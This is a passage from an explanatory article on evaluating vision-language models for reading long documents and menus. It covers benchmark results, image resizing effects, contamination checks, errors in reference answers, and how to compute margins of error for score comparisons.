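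In *InSight-doc*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same questions and on LongDocURL, which has 2,325 questions about 396 documents of about 85 pages each. LongDocURL also marks where the evidence is on the page. They sent each page at 50 and at 100 dpi, which makes 11-point type about 8 and 15 pixels in size.

| Model | MMLongBench-Doc, 50 dpi | 100 dpi | LongDocURL, 50 dpi | 100 dpi |
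|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 61.8 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.0 | 57.2 | 70.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.7 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 68.4 |

Resolution made almost no difference to the Gemini models' scores but a large difference to the others'. Gemini's fixed token budget per image may partly explain this, and the Gemini models could evidently read 8-pixel type. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about 18 points on each benchmark from higher resolution, as expected from its trouble with small letters in Shi's test. On MMLongBench-Doc, GPT-5.4 mini is 16 points behind Gemini 3 Flash at 50 dpi but only 3 behind at 100 dpi. A ranking made at one resolution could easily mislead someone who plans to use another.

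These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 ones or with the human score, because an LLM judge replaced the fixed rules. Li and colleagues also capped the input at 40 pages, less than half of an average LongDocURL document. The table has no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

### Changing the length and nothing else

Long documents differ from short ones in more than length, so a lower score on them doesn't show that length is the cause. *MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from MMLongBench-Doc, keeps each question and its evidence pages fixed. It removes other pages, or adds pages from unrelated documents, until the input reaches a set length between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, roughly 3 to 50 A4 pages at 144 dpi. The questions come from MMLongBench-Doc, LongDocURL and SlideVQA, which covers slide decks.

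| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 67.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.7 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were level at the shortest length and 22 points apart at the longest. All of these models are now old, but the result shows why a test on a few pages can't replace one on fifty. It probably understates the problem in real reports, where last year's branch table is harder to ignore than pages from an unrelated document. ReadBench, by contrast, had a different mix of passages at each length.

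An evaluator can separate the effects on their own documents by marking the evidence pages for, say, 100 answerable questions and asking each question three ways. These results are invented:

| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole report, as images | 55 |
| Evidence pages only, as images | 73 |
| Evidence pages only, typed out | 81 |

The model answers 18 fewer questions correctly when it has the whole report instead of only the evidence pages, and another eight fewer when those pages are images instead of typed text. It gets 19 wrong even from the typed evidence, so a better search program or sharper images probably wouldn't fix those. Selecting the pages also tells the model which ones belong together, so the 18 include failures to combine evidence as well as failures to find it. Unanswerable questions need a separate run on the whole report because they have no evidence pages to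 select.

### Two hundred generated reports

In real documents, length, layout and the number of charts tend to vary together. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tries to vary them separately by generating the documents. A language-model pipeline writes each report from a topic and material retrieved about it. It then picks one of six layouts, choosing at random 40% of the time so that the topic doesn't determine the layout. The pipeline draws every chart from stored data, so the right answer is known without anyone having to read the chart.

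The 200 reports average 51 pages, 17 charts and 20,568 words. Of the 1,788 questions, 597 ask about a single chart or table, and 597 "complex" questions combine two to four pieces of evidence. The other 594 are "cross-modal" questions, which link a statement in the text to a chart elsewhere in the report. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 questions and rejected four. If that rate holds for the rest, about 70 faulty questions remain.

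GPT-5 marks each answer from 0 to 10, and 6 or more counts as correct.

| Model | Overall | Chart | Complex | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.5 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 29.6 |
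| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

To check the judge, GPT-5, the team had two other models mark the answers of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accuracies 3.5 and 1.0 points lower than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more lenient, by 13.5 and 15.6 points, and by over 24 on complex questions, so the team discarded it. Moving the pass mark changed the scores a lot but not the order of the three models in that check. In one run, GPT-4o scored 62.7% with a pass mark of 4 and 29.9% with a pass mark of 8. The check didn't compare the judge with human markers, which would have been stronger evidence than agreement between models. An absolute score such as 42% therefore means little outside this benchmark, but differences of ten points or more probably don't come from the judge.

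Verma and colleagues also divided the chart questions into thirds, by where the chart comes in the report.

| Model, chart questions | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4 | 57.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 |

In the full table, the middle third was the hardest for five of the eight models, but the abstract and conclusion give different counts. Each third has only about 200 questions, so a difference under about nine points could be chance. Only the two large Qwen models and Claude show larger differences, and their patterns differ. In 2024, Ma and colleagues found a steadier decline, with almost every model doing best on evidence from the first pages.

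The abstract also lists "sharp degradation with document length" among the findings, but the paper gives no accuracy by page count. The effect would be hard to measure with these reports anyway. The shortest has 24 pages, so there are no short documents to compare with. The longest has 91 pages, but word counts range only from about 17,000 to 25,000, so many of the longer reports must spread a similar amount of text over more pages. Most models do score lower on the hardest of the five question levels, but that finding is about question difficulty rather than document length.

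The paper compares its scores with published ones on older benchmarks, but its column for MMLongBench-Doc should be read with caution. It lists GPT-4o at 46.3, which is the model's score on questions with text evidence, while its overall accuracy was 42.8. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45.1, far below the 57 to 62 that smaller Gemini models scored in Li and colleagues' test. From this column, Verma and colleagues calculate a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two benchmarks over six models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro really belongs first, the correlation rises to 0.83, and the benchmarks rank models more similarly than the reported figure suggests.

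### Five pages in one image

Verma and colleagues rendered the pages at 144 dpi and joined every five into a vertical strip of up to 7,900 pixels, partly to stay within every provider's limits. The longest report then needs 19 images, below the threshold of 20 at which Anthropic applies a stricter size rule.

Providers shrink images this tall, however. Anthropic notes that for elongated images the limit on the longer side decides the final size. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that limit is 1,568 pixels. Assuming A4 pages, the calculation for 11-point type goes like this:

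1. At 144 dpi, the type is 11 × 144 / 72 = 22 pixels in size, and each page is 1,684 pixels high.
2. Five pages make a strip 8,420 pixels high, which the team's cap reduces to 7,900. The type is now 20.6 pixels.
3. Claude's limit reduces the strip to 1,568 pixels high and about 222 wide. The type is now 20.6 × 1,568 / 7,900 = 4.1 pixels.

A lowercase x would be about two pixels high, too small to read. The strip takes 448 visual tokens, or 90 per page, for about 400 words and often a chart. An appendix gives the usual strip height as about 2,400 pixels, which doesn't fit five ordinary pages, but Claude's limit would give the same 4 pixels either way.

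The other models' figures are less certain. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows GPT-5.6 shrinking a large image to 2,500 patches at the "high" setting. If GPT-5.4 did the same, the type shrank to about 11 pixels, or to about 5 if the longer side was also limited to 2,048 pixels. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default budget is 1,120 tokens per image, or 224 per page. An open model such as Qwen3-VL can process the strip without shrinking it. If it did, the letters stayed at about 21 pixels, five times as large as they were for Claude.

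The ranking seems roughly consistent with these sizes, with Claude near the bottom and the two large Qwen models near the top. But the team also varied the number of pages per image, and those results don't fit that explanation. The middle two columns apply Anthropic's published rules to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Pages per image | Type size for Claude | Tokens per page for Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
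|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 px | 1,551 | 25.8 | 36.9 |
| 2 | 10 px | 560 | 28.8 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 4 px | 90 | 31.4 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 2 px | 22 | 31.2 | 79.2 |

Shrunken type alone can't explain Claude's low score. Single pages should have helped a lot if small type were the main reason, but Claude did worst with them. It also scored almost as well with 2-pixel type as with 4-pixel type.

Some pages may never have reached the models. With one page per image, an average report needs 51 images and the longest needs 91. If a limit on images per request cut off the later ones, accuracy would rise with the number of pages per image, as Gemini's did. Such a limit would also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so badly with single pages here, although Gemini 3 Flash handled them well on MMLongBench-Doc. This is a guess, and the published settings don't confirm it.

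Models may also answer some questions without reading the documents, because the reports cover real subjects. For example, one question asks how the number of women in the US Congress changed after the 1992 election. Asking every question once without images would show how much of each score comes from general knowledge or guessing.

The system prompt also lowered some models' scores. It told models to reply "Not found in the document" if the answer wasn't there, and a model that can't read the page will often do that. Without the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 31.4% to 42.2% and GPT-4o from 38.6% to 42.0%, close to the 42.3% that GPT-5.4 scored with it. Gemini's score hardly changed.

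The order of the lower half of the ranking is therefore not reliable, and the 41-point gap between Gemini and Claude shouldn't be read as a difference in how well they understand long documents. Gemini's first place is more reliable, since smaller Gemini models also led on MMLongBench-Doc, but the size of its lead is not. Verma and colleagues also caution that Gemini may have seen many similar web-rendered charts in training.

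An evaluator can avoid most of this uncertainty by calculating the image size the model will receive before the run. If strips are unavoidable, it also helps to ask the model to copy one line from the last page of each strip, because a model that can't do that isn't being tested on the document.

### Extracting the text first

Another way to fit a long report into the input is to send its text. Verma and colleagues gave GPT-4o text extracted from the PDFs, and it scored 79.8% on complex questions, compared with 36.0% from the strips. On chart questions it scored 29.7% from text and 45.7% from the strips, as one would expect when the numbers are in the chart image.

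The program copied the characters stored in the file, so the text had no recognition errors, which makes this an easier case than OCR on a scan. It stopped at 60,000 characters, about half of an average report. That makes 79.8% surprisingly high, and suggests that much of the evidence comes early or that GPT-4o knew some of the answers. Still, a model that more than doubles its score when it gets the words as text probably couldn't read them in the strips. The 46-point gap on chart questions, which the team takes as a measure of visual perception, compares GPT-4o's score on text with Gemini's on images. For GPT-4o alone the gap is 16 points.

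*DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from an OCR pipeline, a language model working from a VLM's transcript, and a VLM reading the images directly. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Documents | OCR first | VLM transcript first | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pages (DocVQA) | 84.1 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Infographics | 73.5 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
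| Several pages (DUDE) | 51.7 | 48.8 | 49.8 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that OCR is generally more reliable for long documents. But OCR's lead on DUDE is 1.9 points on fewer than 500 questions, which could easily be chance, and DUDE documents average under six pages. Pottanigari and colleagues tested stronger models on PDFs of up to 50 pages and found a nine-point lead for page images. Direct reading has a larger advantage on single pages and infographics, which fits the idea that transcripts lose layout.

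### Retrieval and zooming

In *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering*, Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 150 papers and found that about 80% of the methods retrieve evidence before answering. A typical system computes numerical representations of the question and every page, then passes the few pages closest to the question to the VLM. Newer systems search repeatedly, using what the model has read to decide what to fetch next.

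Retrieval keeps the images large and the input short, but it is weakest on questions that need several pages. For the branch question, a search might return only two of the five regional tables. Both would be clearly relevant, and the model would add up an incomplete total with no sign that anything was missing.

Li and colleagues' InSight-doc gives the model the whole document at low resolution, with no separate search program. The model then selects a region of a page, which the system crops from a higher-resolution copy and adds to the input. The model can do this several times before answering. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B to work this way, first on 17,913 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on 19,236 further questions.

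| Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLongBench-Doc | 50 dpi | 100 dpi |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the pages directly | 33.7 | 51.4 |
| With the zoom tool, untrained | 33.2 | 48.8 |
| With the zoom tool, after training | 50.8 | 58.6 |

The cropping tool did not help the model without training. On LongDocURL at 50 dpi, the model's crops covered at least half of a marked piece of evidence 27.5% of the time before training and 82.3% afterwards. Training also raised its F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions from 48.5 to 74.4 at 50 dpi. With pages at 70 dpi, the system reached 55.6% accuracy in 9.3 seconds per question, against 52.0% in 21.2 seconds for the original model at 140 dpi.

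Some of the gain may come from familiar documents, because the training questions draw on arXiv papers and DUDE, which also supplied documents to MMLongBench-Doc.

The trained model scored 58.6 with its tool, a sharp copy of each page and a limit on the number of zooms. Plain Qwen3-VL-8B will score closer to 51.4. Comparisons with older systems can also credit a new system with what its base model does alone. Li and colleagues report 57.8% for InSight-doc, against 42.1% for the best of the earlier retrieval and zooming systems they compare it with, and they warn that the settings differ. But Qwen3-VL-8B reading directly at 100 dpi already beats that earlier best by nine points, so more than half of InSight-doc's 15.7-point lead probably comes from a newer base model.

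The same applies to a commercial service that accepts a PDF, because the provider may extract the text or select pages before the model receives anything. Testing through the service suits someone who will use it, but the result describes the whole service. To measure the model's contribution, the evaluator can ask the same questions with page images and no tools, then compare the two scores.

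## Ruling out memorised answers and chance differences

There are three ways a model can be marked correct without reading the page, and each has its own check. The page and its answer may have been in the training data. The model may have learned which word usually appears in that spot. Or the reference answer may be wrong, and the model may have memorised it from a public copy of the benchmark.

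| How the model gets the answer | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the page and its answer in training | Change the answer in the image, or use new pages | It gives the old answer, or its score falls on the new pages |
| It guesses the likely word | Print an unlikely word | It writes the likely one |
| It learned a wrong reference answer | Compare the references with the pages | Its answer matches the reference but not the page |

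### Finding pages from the training data

Only a model's developers can search its training data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, explains that the search has to cover images and text together because different datasets reuse the same picture with different questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of pictures. By default, the team removed a training example only if its image closely resembled a test image and its text contained at least 80% of the short word sequences in a test question and its answer.

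The search flagged 0.008% of the training corpus for DocVQA and 0.011% for OCRBench v2. In a corpus of ten million examples, that would be about 800 examples for DocVQA and 1,100 for OCRBench v2. If each of the 800 matched a different question, they would cover about 15% of a 5,349-question DocVQA test set. The search also can't find what the language model inside the VLM memorised before it was connected to images.

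Outsiders have to infer overlap between the test questions and the training data from the model's answers, and the easiest test is to ask the questions without the images. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 on two sets of questions that require reasoning about text in images. Some correct answers were legitimate because the question contained all the numbers or gave a clue, such as "RM" for Malaysia's currency. The remaining correct answers made up 10% of the 482 questions in one set and about 5% of the 330 in the other. The paper calls this a possible contamination risk, not proof, since some could be good guesses.

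A model can score low without the images and still have been trained on the test questions. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025), researchers deliberately trained two open models on the questions of MMStar, a general benchmark. After three passes over the questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score with the images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, but one version's score without them fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.

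Changing the images worked better. The team used an image generator to alter each picture so that a different option became correct, and kept only the altered pictures whose questions people could answer unambiguously.

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not trained on the test | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one pass over the test | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes | 99.0 | 56.0 |
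| LLaVA-1.5-7B, not trained on the test | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three passes | 50.7 | 37.0 |

The altered questions were easier, so the untouched models improved, but the contaminated ones got worse. However, the contaminated models had the test in their data at the very end of training. A commercial model may have been trained on a page only once, among billions of others, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect that.

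### Edited and newly collected text

In 2025, the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) applied the same idea to text in *A Status Check on Current Vision-Language Models in Text Recognition and Understanding*. The team edited images from DocVQA and TextVQA, changing only the answer and anything in the image that depended on it. Accuracy fell on both sets, and the team judged document reading slightly more robust than reading a few words in a street scene. The write-up shows the size of the drops only in a chart.

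The team also collected new images for the recognition tasks in OCRBench, following the procedures of the original datasets. They concluded from the results that the models had overfitted to the kind of images in the benchmark. They describe the strength of some models as slightly overestimated, a much smaller problem than in Park and colleagues' contaminated models. New images can happen to be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them is weaker evidence than a lower score on an edited copy of the same image.

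An evaluator can do the same with menus by changing the price of the risotto from £14.50 to £17.20 in the same typeface. The edit itself may make the text harder to read, so a second copy should have the original price erased and retyped. These results for 100 questions are invented:

| Version of the page | Correct | Wrong answers that repeat the original price |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | Not applicable |
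| Original price retyped | 93 | Not applicable |
| New price | 85 | 7 |

Editing alone causes about one more wrong answer. Of the 15 errors on the new prices, seven repeat a number that is no longer on the page, which suggests the model memorised it. Prices and invoice numbers suit this test better than well-known facts. If someone changes the year of the Companies Act and the model still answers 1956, it may know the law without having seen the page in training.

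Testing on new pages avoids the problem of clumsy edits. An evaluator can photograph menus printed after the model's release or generate pages, as PureDocBench does. Fu and colleagues' unreleased images for OCRBench v2 serve the same purpose as long as they stay private.

### Words the model expects to see

Even on a new page, a model may write what it expects instead of what is printed. One category of BAAI's new benchmark, TRUE, shows imitation brands such as "PolyStation" and asks for the name exactly as it appears. The benchmark has 1,146 items, 573 of them in a harder subset. The table gives scores on that subset for models from 2024 and early 2025.

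| Model | All tasks | Text in scenes | Imitation brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 75.0 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 70.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.9 | 70.2 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.7 | 35.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 56.1 | 60.7 |

All the brand scores are multiples of 1/28, so the category apparently has only 28 items, and the small Qwen model beat the large one by a single brand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did badly on ordinary text in scenes, so its low brand score may not come from a habit of correcting brand names either. To isolate the habit, a test needs the same text in an expected and an unexpected form. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that models could read meaningful words in scenes but failed when meaningless strings replaced them.

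Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, made this comparison on whole pages. They took 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters in three ways: shuffling the inner letters of a word, swapping letters for similar-looking ones, or replacing them at random. The altered words were printed as clearly as the rest. The table gives the word error rate on clean English pages and the points that each change added.

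| System | Clean pages | Shuffled letters | Similar letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Tesseract (classical OCR) | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.30 | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.25 | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.38 | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

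The first five systems score almost the same on clean pages, so an ordinary transcription test would not reveal the difference between them. Gemini 3 Flash also shows that a VLM can copy odd words as faithfully as a classical OCR program.

Only some of the added errors restore the original word. Among the shuffled words that olmOCR got wrong, 59% came out as the original, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash or Tesseract. The paper's text describes these as shares of all altered words, but olmOCR's total error rate is too low for that. Lee and colleagues got a clearer rate from a smaller experiment, in which they highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original for 4.9% of shuffled words, 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters and none of the random strings. It restored up to 10% of shuffled words with four to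 six letters and none with eight or more.

Prompting the model to copy the text exactly, without corrections, removed roughly 30 to 50% of the added errors in two Qwen models, but it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. The choice of prompt therefore depends on whether the user wants a readable menu or a literal copy of a legal document.

Blurred or covered text needs a different test, because the right response is to leave the unreadable part out. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a set of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, obstruction and low contrast. Its annotations mark which text remains reliable. An evaluator can similarly cover a few prices on a menu and count how often the model supplies one anyway.

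Character error rate (CER), the edit distance divided by the length of the text, can hide invented text. An invented but fluent phrase may raise CER no more than a garbled one of the same length, and a reader is much less likely to notice it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that gains on clean modern pages may partly reflect a model's use of regularities in language.

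### Mistakes in the reference answers

Wrong reference answers usually lower the scores of the models that read best. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions and answers in MMLongBench-Doc. In one case, Amazon's return allowance fell from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%, but the reference answer was 60.3%. Ten questions were about a document missing from the benchmark, because a different PDF had its filename.

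In 68 of the 106 cases, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, or the document was missing. A system that read every page perfectly could therefore lose up to about six points under the original references, more than the three-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini at 100 dpi in Li and colleagues' test. The other 38 corrections only clarify the question, for instance by saying which kinds of debt count towards "total debt".

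The reference answers to "how many" questions were also inconsistent. When the item to be counted didn't appear, 14 reference answers were zero and 56 were that the question had no answer. A model that consistently gave either answer would lose points for reasons unrelated to reading.

Zhang, who works at PageIndex, found the errors by examining questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The corrections therefore probably raise that system's score more than others', and the overall error rate remains unmeasured. Zhang also lists about 95 questions where a capable system disagrees with the reference answer but neither answer can be proven right.

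Other audits also start from places where models disagree with the reference. For *Granite Docling V2* (2026), annotators relabelled all 1,649 pages of their version of OmniDocBench, then looked for text on which several strong VLMs agreed but differed from the reference. This finds reference errors efficiently, but the models may also agree because they all corrected the same misprint, so someone has to look at the page. *DatBench* (2026) considered only questions that all 27 of its small models got wrong, and used GPT-5.2 to judge them.

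| Dataset | Questions | Removed as wrong, ambiguous or too blurred |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 2 (0.04%) |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 56 (1.1%) |
| OCRBench v2 | 10,000 | 533 (5.3%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 335 (17.2%) |

These figures are probably minimums, especially for DocVQA, where only six questions were marked wrong for every model. If one model had learned a wrong reference and repeated it, its answer would have been marked correct and the question would never have reached the judge. There seems to be no published example of a VLM repeating a wrong reference from its training data, but methods that look only at disagreements with the reference would be unlikely to find one.

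Checking every item avoids this blind spot. *PolyOCR-Venus* audited all 10,000 items of OCRBench v2 to make version 2.1, fixing swapped field values, wrong option labels and inconsistent currency symbols. Checking a random sample takes less work. If a person checks 200 references against their pages and finds four wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.0%. That estimate is precise enough to show that a one-point lead on the benchmark means little.

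In an audit of *VL-DocIR* (2026), a benchmark for finding pages in long documents, reviewers found 746 of 800 entries fully correct, or 93.25%, with a confidence interval of 91.3 to 94.8%. The sample took a fixed number of entries from each category, so the rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark. Questions spanning several documents had the lowest rate, at 88.5%.

### How much of a score is chance

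Gemini 2.0 Flash found 86.2% of the 1,467 full items on MOTBench's 65 English menus. Another set of 65 menus would have given a somewhat different score. If each dish were a separate trial, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.862 × 0.138 / 1,467) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points either way. But errors tend to cluster on particular menus, so 23 dishes from one menu are less informative than 23 dishes from 23 menus. The design effect measures how much this widens the uncertainty:

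design effect = 1 + (average dishes per menu − 1) × correlation within a menu

The correlation between errors on the same menu is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the model gets each menu entirely right or entirely wrong. Nobody has published this correlation for MOTBench. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 and 22.6 dishes per menu, the design effect is 5.3. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of the design effect raises it to 4.1 points.

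| Correlation within a menu | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent dishes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,467 | ±1.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 706 | ±2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 465 | ±3.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 276 | ±4.1 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 124 | ±6.1 |

It is therefore better to collect more menus than to mark more dishes on each. With the same correlation of 0.2, ten dishes from each of 147 menus would reduce the margin to about 3.0 points for the same amount of marking. The breakdowns by image type are much less certain than the totals. Wu and colleagues report only ten English menus with irregular fonts, containing 155 dishes, so Gemini's 85.2% on them has a margin of about 11 points.

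The simple formula for the margin of error fails for scores near 100%. If a model read all 28 imitation brands correctly, the formula would give a margin of zero, which is too small for so few items. The Wilson interval, which *VL-DocIR* uses, gives a range of 88 to 100%.

### Does 86.2 beat 84.0?

Qwen-VL-Max came second on full items with 84.0%, ahead of GPT-4.5 with 83.9%. Gemini led Qwen-VL-Max by 33 dishes, or 2.2 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of independent dishes, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.6 points, which is more than the lead. With the design effect of 5.3, it would be 5.9 points, and getting it below 2.2 points would take about 450 menus. Gemini might therefore not be more accurate than Qwen-VL-Max.

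The models read the same menus, however, so a paired comparison is fairer. Glare that spoils a menu for both models lowers both scores but barely changes the difference between them. What matters is the number of dishes that only one model got right:

margin on the difference ≈ 1.96 × √(dishes only A got right + dishes only B got right) / all dishes

Suppose Gemini got 83 dishes right that Qwen-VL-Max got wrong, and Qwen-VL-Max got 50 right that Gemini got wrong. The margin of error is 1.5 points, so Gemini's 2.2-point lead would be distinguishable from chance. If the figures were 183 and 150, the lead would be the same but the margin of error would be 2.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

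This still treats dishes as independent, so the last step is to compare the two models menu by menu. Gemini reads an average of half a dish more per menu correctly. That lead would be convincing if the difference in correct dishes had a standard deviation of less than about two dishes across menus. A lead that came mostly from three menus would vary too much to meet that condition.

An evaluator with the scores for each dish can skip the formulas, and the guess of 0.2, by resampling the menus:

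1. Draw 65 menus at random from the 65, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores on that draw.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the lead probably isn't due to which menus happened to be in the test. The same method works for long documents, where questions about one report share its layout and print quality. Readers can't run this calculation for MOTBench because its paper gives only totals and scores by image type. MOTBench also compared 24 models, and the top model among that many has usually had some luck, so its lead would probably shrink on new menus.

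### What to report

Anyone repeating or comparing a test needs the following details, shown here for a test on photographed menus.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Image size | The size sent and the size after the provider's resizing, such as 3,840 by 2,160 pixels reduced to 2,576 by 1,449, with the smallest dish names 20 pixels high |
| Prompt | The full wording, including what to do about unreadable text and dishes without a price |
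| Model version | The exact model name, the date of the run, and the settings for image detail and thinking |
| Item-level scores | A file with each dish, its reference, the model's answer and the mark |
| Intervals | The 95% interval from resampling menus, and the numbers of menus and dishes |
| Typed-text baseline | The score when the model receives the menu as typed text |
| Pages and references | Where and when the pages were collected, and how many errors a random check of the references found |

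The typed-text baseline is useful even for transcription, where the model only has to copy. If the model receives a typed menu and still lists the soup once when the reference lists it in two sizes, the prompt or the scoring rules are at fault. Subtracting these errors gives a better estimate of how many dishes the model misread.
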